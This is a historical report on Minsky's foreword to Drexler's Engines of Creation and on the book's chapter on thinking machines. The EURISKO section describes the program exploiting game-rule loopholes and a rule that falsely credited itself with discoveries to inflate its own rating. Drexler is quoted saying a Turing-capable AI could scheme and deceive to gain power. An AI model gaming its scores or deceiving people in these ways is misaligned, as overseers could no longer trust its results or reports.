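# Marvin Minsky's sponsorship of Eric Drexler and the path from nanotechnology to AI risk thinking

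## Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler and the ideas at issue

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was a founder of artificial intelligence (AI). K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is the American engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology". In 1986 Minsky wrote the foreword to Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation*, a work of popular science about machines the size of molecules, and vouched for its technical soundness. Much of the book is hopeful, but Drexler also named self-copying machines and thinking machines as basic threats to people and to life on Earth. The Singularity Institute, an early organisation devoted to building a superhuman AI that would be good for humanity, was founded fourteen years later.

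In 1986, a warning about advanced AI reached the public in a book endorsed by Minsky, who had spent three decades trying to build intelligent machines. Only the text of his foreword can show whether he meant to endorse the warning as well as the engineering.

### The two men before 1986

Minsky grew up in New York, served in the US Navy and studied at Harvard and Princeton. In 1951 he built a machine that simulated a network of nerve cells. It used about four hundred vacuum tubes, as Minsky recalled in *Smart Machines* (1996), and could imitate a rat learning its way through a maze. He joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958. A year later he and John McCarthy founded its Artificial Intelligence Project, according to Optica's *Marvin Minsky*, and the project grew into the MIT AI Laboratory. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969 and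 became a founding member of the MIT Media Lab in 1985, according to MIT News's 2016 obituary, *Marvin Minsky, "father of artificial intelligence," dies at 88*. His main idea by then came from work in the 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert tried to give a machine eyes and hands and found that no single way of recognising an object worked dependably. Looking for edges failed when something hid them, for example, and looking for surfaces failed in other cases. Minsky concluded that a mind must be a collection of many fallible methods, and this became the basis of *The Society of Mind*, which appeared at about the same time as Drexler's book. He also thought science fiction writers were the most important original thinkers in the culture. His friends among them included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and, later, Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity.

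Drexler started out in space engineering. In his 1973 application to MIT, he said he wanted to investigate space colonies, according to Times Higher Education's review, *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*. A UC Santa Barbara account of the same history describes him as a onetime protégé of Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who campaigned for space settlements. He earned a bachelor's degree in interdisciplinary science in 1977 and a master's in 1979. His master's thesis, *Design of a high performance solar sail system* (1979), concerned a spacecraft propelled by sunlight reflecting off a very thin sheet. In *High performance solar sails and related reflecting devices* (1979), Drexler calculated that his sails would deliver 20 to 80 times the thrust, for their mass, of the unfolding sails others had proposed, and he thought them good enough to fetch raw materials from asteroids. By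 May 1981, when he argued for such sails in *L5 News*, he was on the board of the L-5 Society, which promoted space settlement. He was a research affiliate at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory from 1980 to 1986. The biographical entry *Kim Eric Drexler* dates his first thoughts about molecular machines to the spring of 1977, while he was still working on space.

### Feynman's talk

Histories of molecular nanotechnology usually start with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), Feynman asked how small the laws of physics allow people to make things. His opening example was writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. The text would have to shrink by a factor of 25,000, but each dot of a printed picture would still cover about a thousand atoms, which left room to go smaller.

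He then imagined an operator using levers to drive mechanical hands at one quarter of normal size. The hands would make quarter-size tools and use them to build another set of hands at one sixteenth. At every stage the workers would have to improve the precision of their equipment before going on. If each set of hands made ten sets of the next size down, six stages would yield a million tiny lathes, each about four thousand times smaller than an ordinary one. Even a billion of them would use less than 2 percent of the material in one full-size lathe. What he called the final question was whether people could one day place atoms one by one in any chemically stable arrangement they liked, and he saw nothing in physics against it.

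In the talk, Feynman took living cells as his inspiration, since a cell stores information, makes substances and moves about, all on a minute scale. He also linked small size to machine intelligence. He suggested that a computer with millions of times as many elements as those of 1959 could make judgments and choose its own methods of calculation, but that with the components of the day it might have to be the size of the Pentagon. The idea that very small parts might make thinking machines possible therefore predates Drexler's writing.

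Feynman's talk probably had little influence at the time. He rarely returned to the subject, and the talk did not become widely known until the 1990s, as the physicist Donald Eigler points out in *Feynman's Vision*. Drexler had cited it a decade earlier, in the first sentence of his first paper on molecular machines.

### The 1981 paper

Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed starting with molecules and working up, whereas Feynman had started with large machines and worked down. Drexler observed that microchip makers were following Feynman's route and would run into trouble because they handled atoms in bulk, and at small enough sizes the graininess of matter spoils the product.

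Drexler started with protein. Living cells already contain working molecular machines, such as ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions; the rotary motor that drives a swimming bacterium; and the proteins that pull in muscle. He drew up a table matching parts of ordinary machinery with molecules. Collagen fibres could serve as cables, the bacterial motor as a motor, and a single chemical bond, free to rotate, as a bearing. Molecules with matching surfaces stick together unaided, which made assembly easier than it looked. Biochemists had already put a ribosome together in a test tube from more than fifty separate proteins.

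The hard part was designing new proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what the protein can do. In 1981 chemists could not predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids, but Drexler argued that engineers could still design proteins because prediction and design are different tasks. Natural selection keeps proteins that fold reliably enough for the cell, whether or not chemists can easily predict their shapes. An engineer can choose only sequences whose shapes are easy to predict.

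Drexler supported this by counting possible sequences. There are twenty common kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 1,000 can have 20¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, or roughly 10¹³⁰⁰. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ usable designs remain. The arithmetic is correct, but it establishes only that good designs would exist under that assumption. An engineer also has to find one, and for that he relied on known ways of stabilising a fold, better computer simulation, and trial and error.

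From designed proteins the plan runs in two further steps:

1. Engineers use the proteins to build a tiny manipulator. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid and react where they happen to collide. The manipulator would hold one molecule still and press another against it at a chosen spot, so that a bond forms there and nowhere else.
2. Protein machines of this kind then build tougher successors. Proteins need water and moderate temperatures, whereas the second generation would consist of compact, rigid structures able to work in a vacuum or in extreme heat and cold, with a far wider choice of chemical reactions.

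Drexler expected the objection that if such machines were possible and useful, life would have evolved them. He answered that the same reasoning would imply that the wheel is useless and that bone is a better material than graphite composite. Evolution can produce only what it can reach through small steps. He also addressed assembly errors, pointing out that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ units and that engineers routinely design around far higher failure rates. A sceptic would have to maintain that protein design would stay out of reach indefinitely, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build better ones.

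Drexler acknowledged that this is an argument from analogy. Each step resembles something that nature or industry had already done, and he offered no mathematical proof or detailed design. The first step went well. By 1988 chemists had designed a protein from scratch, alpha-4, that was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size. They did this without solving the general prediction problem, as Drexler had said they could. Progress on the later steps has been much slower. In 2020 the chemistry paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* described the use of molecular machines to drive chemical reactions as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage.

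The paper says almost nothing about danger and nothing about artificial intelligence. In a single sentence near the end, Drexler advises people who care about humanity's long-range future to consider the "opportunities and dangers" of the technology. He also remarks in passing that automated molecular factories could make more factory equipment as well as goods, so the cost of labour would approach zero, a point with larger implications than its placement suggests. Drexler thanked five people for comments and criticism, but not Minsky. Judging by the published record, the core technical idea took shape without Minsky.

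### Assemblers, replicators and the singularity

The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi, not Drexler, coined the word "nanotechnology". He used it in 1974 for very precise machining, as MIT Technology Review notes, and scientists now apply it to all sorts of materials with nanometre-sized features. Drexler's proposal to build things by placing molecules with atomic precision has a narrower name, *molecular nanotechnology*.

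The central device in that proposal is the *assembler*, a hypothetical programmable molecular machine that could build almost any stable structure from simple molecules. The term is a new name for the second-generation machine of the 1981 paper. In 1986 Drexler compared the assembler to a ribosome, which can make only proteins, but with a much larger set of tools that might let it make diamond fibre or a computer smaller than a bacterium.

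An assembler could also make another assembler. A machine that can copy itself is a *replicator*. Feynman's hands multiplied too, but each generation was smaller than the last, the process ended at the smallest scale, and a person operated the hands throughout. A replicator makes copies of its own size, which make more copies in turn, so thirty doublings turn one machine into about a billion. This growth is how a microscopic device could produce a rocket engine cheaply. It is also the source of the "gray goo" scenario, in which uncontrolled replicators consume the living world. An assembler need not be a replicator, since an engineer could design one that never copies itself, and a replicator such as a bacterium can build very little besides copies of itself.

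The *singularity*, a term from the history of AI, here means the creation of intelligence greater than human and the unpredictable change that people expect to follow. The reasoning behind the word is that nobody can forecast in detail what minds better than their own will do. A *singularitarian*, a name in use by 2000, is someone who works to bring the singularity about, and usually to make it turn out well. A person can expect or dread a singularity without being a singularitarian.

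In this report, "AI risk thinking" means the view that AI more capable than people could escape human control and then end or displace humanity, whatever its makers intended. The term could also cover other worries, including lost jobs, biased decisions and governments that use AI to spy on their citizens. Drexler discussed both the danger from AI itself and the danger from people who direct it, such as those governments, in the same chapter of his book. This makes it easy to credit him with more or less of the later view than he held.

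The question is what passed from Minsky, through Drexler, to the people who organised around that view. It might have been an argument about machines that outgrow their makers, or something more practical, such as the reputation that a famous professor lends to a young author or an institute where people with the same concerns could meet. Or people who told the story afterwards may have made the connection look much neater than it was. Historians can check a foreword, a thesis supervision, a seat on an advisory board or a citation. Similarity between two sets of ideas is weaker evidence, because the ideas could have come from other sources. Feynman had already connected tiny components with thinking machines in 1959, and anyone could buy the science fiction that Minsky admired.

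## Minsky's foreword to Engines of Creation, 1986

### How Drexler knew Minsky

Drexler and Minsky knew each other at MIT before the book appeared, but it is uncertain when and how they first met. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight advisor MIT Prof Marvin Minsky 1927 2016* (2016), Christine Peterson, who founded the institute with Drexler, recalled that Minsky had advised it from its earliest days and, before that, its predecessor, the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group. She did not say how the two men met. They may have met through the space movement, though the evidence is circumstantial. Drexler was on the board of the L-5 Society by 1981, and Minsky took part that year in a Citizens Advisory Council on National Space Policy, according to the National Space Society's *NSS Pays Tribute to Late NSS Governor Dr. Marvin Minsky*.

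Drexler told few people about molecular machines for three or four years after he had the idea because he worried about the physical risks, according to *It's a Small, Small World*, a feature about him in Reason magazine. If he had the idea in the spring of 1977, he kept quiet until about the time of his 1981 paper. This helps explain why that paper has only one sentence on danger. It also suggests that Drexler worried about the technology before Minsky had any recorded connection with it, so he probably did not get the worry from Minsky.

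According to the historian McCray's *California Dreamin'* (2012), Drexler and Peterson, who were married, left Massachusetts for California in 1985, Drexler finished the book there, and Minsky supervised his doctorate afterwards. Minsky therefore wrote his foreword when Drexler was about thirty, had no doctorate and lived on the other side of the country. Later accounts sometimes blur this order, and the Foresight Institute's *A bird's-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology* describes Drexler writing the book on the way to a doctorate in Minsky's part of MIT. In a later speech reported by MIT Technology Review, Drexler called Minsky "my mentor at MIT" and recalled that Minsky recommended rudeness as a way of advancing science.

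### Minsky's own tiny machines

Minsky had wanted to build very small machines since he was a student. Minsky (1995) wrote in *Virtual Molecular Reality* that he and two friends, Tom Etter and Rollo Silver, talked in college about a machine shop with miniature lathes and milling machines. They took the idea partly from Robert Heinlein's *Waldo*, whose hero has very weak muscles, lives in orbit and invents remote-controlled hands to do his work on Earth.

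The friends planned to use the shop to make tools a tenth of the size, then use those tools to make a shop ten times smaller again. Motors and bearings that work at one size may fail at the next, so the friends allowed ten years to solve the problems of each step. Nine such steps would shrink a shop one metre across to a nanometre, a billionth of a metre. That would take eighty or ninety years, and Minsky said eighty. The plan resembles Feynman's shrinking hands and would be about a decade older. But Minsky published this account when Feynman's talk was already well known, and he may have remembered the plan as more like Feynman's than it was.

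Minsky did build some small devices. In 1955, with help from Ned Feder, he made an electrically controlled micromanipulator that could write a person's name in letters less than a thousandth of a millimetre in size. An operator could estimate the force at the tip by vibrating the probe and seeing how far it moved. The atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by touch, uses much the same principle and can detect single atoms. Minsky said he had never thought to make his own probe that sensitive and had foolishly failed to invent the microscope.

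He and Silver also made computer parts that ran on water. They cut grooves and holes into plastic sheets, laid small rods or balls in some of the grooves, and pressed the sheets together. A three-inch column of water drove the circuits at 30 cycles a second. Nobody showed much interest. When Drexler later designed molecular computers out of sliding rods, Minsky liked them because they resembled computers built from Tinkertoy, the construction set of wooden rods and spools he had played with as a child.

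Minsky gave Tinkertoy as one reason for his attachment to nanotechnology. When he built things out of wood, he forgot to allow for the width of the saw, so every piece came out about a sixteenth of an inch wrong and the errors added up. Parts from a construction set either fit or they don't, and a few kinds of part can make an endless variety of structures. Molecules have the same advantages, because two molecules of one kind are exactly alike. Drexler was also offering a short cut, since engineers who could begin with molecules could skip all the intermediate machine shops.

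Minsky thought most arguments against nanotechnology were really arguments against life, since living cells prove that microscopic machinery can exist. The sceptics also reminded him of the critics of AI who insisted that no machine could be conscious but could not explain what consciousness was. He gave this account of his motives several years after the foreword, to an audience that already shared his enthusiasm, but the machines he built in the 1950s make it believable. All of these are reasons to think that nanotechnology would work, but they have no bearing on whether it would be safe.

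### The argument of the foreword

Minsky begins by calling the book original, ambitious and "technically sound". He then asks how anyone can predict where technology will lead. He thinks science fiction writers have done best, perhaps because they cared as much about the pressures and choices facing a society as about its machines. He agrees with Arthur C. Clarke that nobody can predict technology in detail more than about fifty years ahead, because people who could see a distant invention that clearly could probably build it much sooner. He adds that social changes are just as hard to predict.

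A long forecast is therefore like "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", and such towers are untrustworthy. To illustrate with numbers that are not Minsky's, if a forecast has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35 percent. Minsky's remedy is to support each important step in several different ways before going on to the next. If every step in this example has two independent arguments, either of which would be enough and each with a 90 percent chance of being sound, then each step holds 99 percent of the time and the whole forecast about 90 percent. The arguments must be independent, because two that share a mistaken assumption will fail together.

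He also demands that the foundations be firm and that the forecaster not rely on private judgment alone, because everyone has wishes and fears that distort their thinking without their noticing. In Minsky's opinion, Drexler meets all these demands. He has built on the soundest parts of existing technical knowledge, he gives several supports for each important argument, and for many years he has put his ideas to both the most conservative sceptics and the most wishful dreamers around MIT, sometimes changing his mind as a result. The demand for several supports closely resembles Minsky's own theory in *The Society of Mind*.

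Minsky offers no examples, but the first chapter contains some. To show that chemists will be able to design proteins, Drexler cites a design strategy that Carl Pabo had published in *Nature*, short chains that folded as their makers intended, a protein made from scratch with properties like those of a toxin in bee venom, and natural enzymes that biochemists had altered with predictable results. These are the separate pieces of evidence Minsky asks for, but they all concern protein design, the first step in Drexler's argument. For assemblers, a later step, he had analogy and calculation but no laboratory results.

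The foreword then follows the book's chain of consequences. Machines that stack atoms could make stronger and lighter materials, and so better spacecraft. They could make devices that travel through the capillaries and repair cells, which might cure disease and reverse ageing. People could also assemble huge numbers of tiny parts into intelligent machines, perhaps with trillions of processors working at once. The processors would make descriptions, compare them with recorded patterns and draw on the memory of everything they had tried before. Building such machines would be possible only "once we learned how to do it", because nanotechnology would supply the hardware but someone would still have to discover how to make it think.

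Minsky plays down the inventions of his own lifetime to show how large the change could be. He argues that television changed the world less than radio did, and radio less than the telephone. Aeroplanes cut journeys from days to hours, but trains and cars had already made the bigger change by cutting them from weeks to days. He says nanotechnology could affect material life more than the move from sticks and stones to metal and cement, or the arrival of electricity. His largest claim in the foreword is about AI, his own field. He compares its effect on how people think, and on how they think about themselves, only to that of language and writing.

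Minsky also returns to Clarke's limit, which he says hardly matters once machines are stacking atoms, because fifty years could then bring more change than all the time since nearly the Middle Ages. A reader could draw the opposite conclusion, since faster change should shorten the period anyone can foresee. This is close to the idea of a singularity, but Minsky attributes the difficulty of prediction to the speed of change, not to minds greater than human.

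### What Minsky left out

Near the end, Minsky lists what is at stake: wealth or poverty, health or sickness, "peace or war". In each case, the outcome depends on how people direct the technology. He indicates that people could use the coming machines badly, but not that the machines might escape their control. He does not mention gray goo, an AI that displaces humanity, or even that an assembler could copy itself.

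Some evidence suggests that Minsky also approved of Drexler's warnings. He praises Drexler for offering many proposals on how to evaluate the possibilities instead of a neutral catalogue, and he calls the book the best attempt so far to prepare people to think about what they might become. He approves of the effort to look ahead, and the chapters on danger are a large part of that effort. Forewords are also short and meant to recommend a book, so silence about a chapter is weak evidence of disagreement with it. In a later talk to the Foresight Institute, Minsky spoke of "dreadful prospects", though his main concern was how to catch malicious people in time. In 1986 he vouched for the engineering and for Drexler's seriousness, but gave no opinion on whether replicators or thinking machines could end human life.

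### The reviews, and the use of Minsky's name

In the 15 April issue of Kirkus Reviews (1986), two weeks before the book's release date, the reviewer discussed Minsky before Drexler. The foreword by an authority on AI had suggested that the book would be about ever smaller computers. The reviewer called Minsky's outlook bullish and thought Drexler's even more so. The reviewer found a lot of "cockeyed optimism" and some blurry thinking and misquotation, but thought Drexler clever enough to answer his critics and to consider totalitarian uses and the need for safeguards. A catalogue notice for the hardback, priced at $17.95, repeats parts of Minsky's foreword almost word for word, including the choice between wealth and poverty, health and sickness, peace and war.

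The sceptical reviewers mostly did not dispute the chemistry. Terence Monmaney, who reviewed Drexler for *The New York Times Book Review*, found the book clear and hopeful but thought it unlikely that nanotechnology would sweep the world within ten to fifty years. He pointed out that computers and the moon landings had not brought utopia, and he doubted that nanotechnology would. In *Library Journal*, Kurt Baumgartner of the International Minerals & Chemical Corporation complained that Drexler kept straying into philosophy, politics and defence, but he expected the technology to become real. A. J. Read, in the library magazine *Choice*, found the case plausible and recommended the book to colleges, but thought its forty pages of notes useless because the text had no markers leading to them. Minsky had praised Drexler for giving each argument several supports, but an ordinary reader would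 have had trouble tracing them.

Reviewers who liked the book disagreed about its dangers. Read mentioned that misuse of the technology could annihilate life. G. Harry Stine, a science fiction writer, called the book seminal in Reason's *From Alchemy to Androids*. He worried about people who would use nanotechnology to gain power over others, but he thought the biggest danger to its development was control by government bureaucracies. His only comment on artificial people was to ask why humanity should create its own competition when it already had plenty. By contrast, Foresight International's review, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, praised Drexler for trying to set an agenda for regulating a technology before it existed.

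At least one other AI researcher, the roboticist Hans Moravec, discussed the book. His *Book Review* (Moravec, 1986) appeared in the October issue of *Technology Review*, a magazine for technical readers. The book's sales are much less clear. The Foresight Institute calls it "bestselling" without giving a number, but it is Drexler's own institute and not a neutral source. McCray describes extensive newspaper and magazine coverage in the late 1980s, which is evidence of publicity but not of sales.

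The clearest example of Minsky's name being used to support Drexler appeared in COMPUTE!, a magazine for home computer users. In its *Editor's Notes* (October 1987), the editorial director Richard Mansfield assured readers that Drexler was not a mystic on the fringes of science, because noted scientists, including Minsky, backed his ideas. Mansfield then explained how one replicator could become 68 billion in about ten hours, and warned that the first replicators could make human muscle and mind irrelevant. He did not mention that Minsky's foreword discussed neither point. Eighteen months after *Engines of Creation* was published, Minsky's endorsement of Drexler's engineering was already lending credibility to Drexler's warnings.

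## What the book said about thinking machines

Minsky writes in the foreword that nanotechnology will let people build intelligent machines once they have learned how, but he does not say how they might learn. Drexler takes up that question in chapter 5, "Thinking Machines". He argues that it is natural to expect machine intelligence, and that the first machines to matter will be tireless designers, not talking companions.

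### Minds from variation and selection

Drexler starts with things that have no mind. Strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can multiply in a test tube. The strands that copy best become common, and after many rounds they "behave" as if they had a purpose. Some bacteria use a crude form of trial and error. They swim straight while conditions improve, and when conditions worsen they tumble and set off in a random direction, which gradually carries them towards food. A flatworm can learn which way to turn in a simple maze by trying both ways and repeating the turn that worked.

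All these creatures have to act in order to find out what works, which is slow and can be fatal. Drexler then draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that genes can equip a brain with an internal model of the world. An animal with such a model can test an action in it first and drop the action if the result looks dangerous. It can also improve the model by giving more weight to the versions that have guided it well. Imitation and language then let good models outlive the individuals who found them. People go on to revise their standards for judging ideas, and even their goals. For example, they find that honesty is useful and come to value it for its own sake. Drexler traces the origin of science and ethics to this process. He does not ask in this chapter whether a learning machine's goals might shift in the same way.

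Drexler drew here on Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, much of which he had read in manuscript. In Minsky's theory, the mind is a society of agencies that communicate, cooperate and compete. Each agency consists of simpler agents, one of which may do little more than guide a hand to a cup. When people blurt out words they did not intend, it is a symptom of discord among the agents. Drexler adds that memes, Richard Dawkins's name for ideas that spread by imitation, are also agents, which teaching installs in the mind, and two ideas can conflict in someone's mind only if both are present there.

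This makes machine intelligence less startling. If no single part of a mind is intelligent, engineers can hope to build one from unintelligent parts. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) had already attacked what he called the "Single Agent" theory, the belief that a little person deep inside does the real thinking. He also thought that a genius has an unusual combination of fairly ordinary abilities. A child who happened on a better way to learn might use it to find still better ways, and the growth could be exponential. Drexler likewise sees no magic in genius, only quick variation and effective selection. He cites Minsky's book and not this essay, so the similarity in their views of genius may mean only that the two men thought alike.

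An engineer who accepts the theory that a mind consists of simple agents still has to discover which agents it needs and how to connect them.

Drexler answers several objections to AI. To critics who pointed to the stupidity of existing computers, he replies that steam locomotives never flew, although aircraft engines later used some of the same mechanical principles. Others said that people cannot build anything smarter than themselves. He answers that our speechless ancestors produced more intelligent descendants through evolution, without thinking about it. In his notes he responds to Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*. He calls Dreyfus's argument loose, but his better reply is that his own case holds even if Dreyfus is right, because automated design does not require what Dreyfus would count as genuine intelligence, and a machine that copied the brain's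 wiring would work at a level where the objections do not apply.

### Technical AI and social AI

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if someone typing questions to it and to a person could not reliably tell which was which. Drexler doubted that passing this test was the best target for research. He divided the field by subject matter into *technical AI*, which deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering and science, and *social AI*, which deals with human minds and leads towards machines that could pass Turing's test.

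Drexler expected technical AI to have the greater effect on the race to develop new technology, including assemblers. He also thought it might be easier to build, because a machine can design a good pump without resembling a person. To pass Turing's test, a machine needs knowledge and intelligence and must also imitate the human kind. He thought engineers would recognise the pump-designing machine's intelligence from its work, even if writers and politicians insisted that an intelligent machine must be able to talk.

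The boundary between technical and social AI is not sharp. Drexler says in his notes that both might grow from a common basis, and that efforts to make technical AI useful would lead people to teach it to understand human speech and wishes. He calls a system with both abilities, and with control of energy, materials and assemblers, a "genie machine", because it would produce whatever its owner asked for. The notes also contain his clearest warning about social AI. A machine able to pass Turing's test would have to set goals and plan as people do, so it could "plot and scheme", perhaps to persuade people to give it more information and ability. It would also be good at deception, because the test rewards it. Drexler discusses such threats more fully in chapter 11.

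### EURISKO

By the mid-1980s, engineers had programs that could turn a description of a computer chip's function into a detailed layout with little human help, but these programs did not learn from one job to the next. Drexler cited EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat and others developed at Stanford University, as evidence that a machine could do better. The early singularitarians later took up EURISKO as well.

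EURISKO ran on *heuristics*, rules of thumb that suggest what to try and what to avoid. Lenat stored heuristics in the same format as all other concepts, as a set of labelled slots, so a heuristic could change other heuristics as well as concepts such as numbers or spaceships. One slot named the concept's creator, and another rated its worth between 0 and 1,000. *EURISKO* (1983) describes eight subjects Lenat had tried the program on. The most famous was a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron.

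Each player in the game spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and the fleets then fight. Each ship has about fifty features, such as armour, engines, fuel and guns. With ten choices for each, there are about 10⁵⁰ possible designs for one ship, far too many for any computer to try. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, discarded illegal versions and simulated battles between the rest. After a battle, it compared the winning fleet with the losing one and proposed several rules that could each explain the result. It checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The successful rules then guided the next changes. Each morning Lenat threw out the rules he thought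 were bad and rewarded the ones he liked.

The fleet Lenat took to the national tournament in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. His opponents typically had about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange destroyed fifteen of Lenat's ships and only five of his opponent's, but Lenat had enough ships to absorb the loss. After four exchanges he had 46 ships left and his opponent had one. He won the championship without having played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 he won again with a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour.

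In his 1983 paper Lenat said he looked forward to the next contest, but he never entered it. He told the journalist George Johnson that the organisers had said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time. Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) is based partly on interviews with Lenat.

Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win and EURISKO about 40 percent, and said neither could have won alone. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one person objected that even 40 percent is probably too high, because Lenat was promoting his own program and may have used it mainly for tedious calculations, but also admitted to knowing nothing about the game. Lenat's account gives some evidence that the program contributed, since his starting fleet was close to what the game's designers had calculated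 to be the best, and the winning fleet differed from it in almost every way. But the account is his own, and his morning selections shaped the result throughout.

Lenat said plainly that EURISKO had uncovered loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, so the ship fought on unimpaired. Drexler left this out of chapter 5, though his notes cite the pages where Lenat explained it.

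The omission matters because Drexler expected later systems to evolve airliners and missiles in simulators, just as EURISKO had evolved fleets. A program that searches for the highest score in a simulation may exploit mistakes in the simulation as readily as it finds good designs. This is harmless in a game, where a design only has to work under the game's rules, but an aircraft designed this way could fail in real air. Drexler did expect engineers to leave margins for error and test the final designs, which would catch some of these failures.

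Drexler did report a different kind of cheating, in which a rule that EURISKO generated reached the highest possible rating because it was credited with discoveries it had not made. According to Johnson, the rule searched for the concepts with the highest ratings and entered its own name as their creator. Drexler compared such rules to parasites and reported that Lenat had strengthened the program's "mental immune system" with other rules that removed them. He presented the cheating as a fault that an attentive programmer could fix.

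EURISKO was also a poor example of a machine that improves itself without limit. According to Johnson, it made parts of its own code more efficient. But Lenat had wanted it to rewrite the code that controlled its operation, and he reported that every attempt produced bugs. It also devised no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought this might be because great mathematicians had already explored those fields so well. Drexler mentions in passing that the program had shortcomings, and in his notes he names the one Lenat considered most serious, its limited ability to invent new ways of representing information.

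### Design-ahead

Automated engineering mattered so much to Drexler because he had argued in chapter 3 that engineers can design a machine long before anyone can make it, if they already understand the physical laws it depends on. Scientific discoveries can't be predicted in the same way, since knowing one in advance would mean having already made it. Engineers can also work without exact figures. They don't need the exact strength of a bridge cable, for instance, as long as they can show that it exceeds the load. Leonardo da Vinci drew sound gears and ball bearings centuries before craftsmen could make the parts precisely enough, because he understood levers and geometry. His flying machines failed because nobody yet understood aerodynamics.

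Drexler called designing for future tools *design-ahead*, and some chip companies were already doing it. He expected companies and governments to do the same for assemblers. They would first specify what a standard assembler could do, then build up a library of devices it could make and procedures for making them. The first crude assembler would build a standard one, which could then build anything in the library, including more assemblers. Years of quiet design work done on computers could turn into hardware almost at once, in enormous quantities. Drexler thought people's survival might depend on what they chose to design in advance.

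Automated engineering would make this jump larger. Programs that could invent and simulate molecular machines would help produce the first assembler sooner and fill the library faster. The two technologies would reinforce each other, since assemblers could build better computers, and better computers could run better design programs. This is the book's strongest connection between nanotechnology and AI, and it does not require a machine that resembles a person.

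### Copying the brain

Drexler admitted that programming human-level AI would require new science, which put it "beyond firm projection" by the standard of chapter 3. He was much more confident about assemblers, so he looked for a way to build an intelligent machine without anyone having to discover how intelligence works.

Drexler proposed building a thinking machine by copying the brain. Molecular machines the size of viruses would study the brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Engineers would learn how neurons respond to their inputs, build artificial devices that respond the same way, and connect them in the same pattern. He argued that if every part and connection is right, the whole must be right too. Engineers could therefore reproduce the patterns of thought without understanding them, he thought, much as a photocopier reproduces a page without reading it.

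Copying a brain is harder than the comparison with a photocopier suggests. The photocopier's designers knew that only the marks on the paper mattered, but someone copying a brain would have to know which features of a cell affect thought, or else copy far more detail than necessary. Drexler allowed for some of this complexity. He knew that synapses, the junctions between neurons, change as a person learns, so he gave each artificial synapse a tiny computer to manage the changes. But he still assumed that a neuron is simple enough for an engineer to understand and imitate. His approach requires a detailed theory of the neuron instead of a theory of the mind. Such a theory is probably easier to get, but it would also be new science.

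This version of AI also depends on nanotechnology, both for the tools to study the brain and for the parts to rebuild it. A faithful copy of a human brain would understand people, so it would be a form of social AI, which Drexler thought was harder to build and obviously dangerous. Yet in the next part of the chapter he describes his brainlike machine as an engineer.

### A million times faster

Drexler estimated how fast such a machine would think by comparing its parts with the brain's. A synapse responds in about a thousandth of a second. Experimental transistors of the time switched in about 12 trillionths of a second, nearly a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller speedup limits the whole system, so he took one million as the ratio of the machine's speed to the brain's.

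Drexler thought the machine's speed advantage over the brain could be more than a million because the machine would be small. If there are 10¹⁵ synapses and each is given a mechanical computer of 0.0003 cubic microns, the computers fill only 0.3 cubic centimetres. He allowed the same again for their memory and about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre for wiring and switches. The device would fit in one cubic centimetre, compared with roughly 1,000 for a brain. Because it would be a tenth as wide, signals would travel a tenth as far, and the advantage would rise to ten million. He used one million in his example because of heat.

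The example is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with cooling water running through it. Drexler assumes that a brain running a million times faster gives off a million times the heat. His figure of 15 megawatts therefore implies 15 watts for an ordinary brain. The rest follows by arithmetic:

- Ten seconds at a millionfold speed equal 10⁷ seconds of human thought, or about 2,778 hours. At eight hours a day that is 347 days, which Drexler rounds to a year's work by an engineer.
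- In the same ten seconds the machine uses 150 million joules, or about 42 kilowatt-hours. Drexler priced this at about a dollar, and the engineer's year at tens of thousands of dollars.
- An hour contains 360 such periods, so the machine does more than three centuries of work in an hour.

The arithmetic is correct, but the heat may be overstated. Drexler writes in his notes that copper conducts about forty million times better than nerve tissue. If the currents rise a millionfold, heating from electrical resistance rises by a million squared, divided by forty million, which is only about 25,000 times.

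Drexler then cited John McCarthy, Minsky's old partner at MIT, who had moved to Stanford. McCarthy said that if engineers can put the equivalent of one human mind in a metal skull, they can put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. Drexler added that a large power station could run them all at ten thousand times human speed. At 15 watts per brain, this comes to 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large plant.

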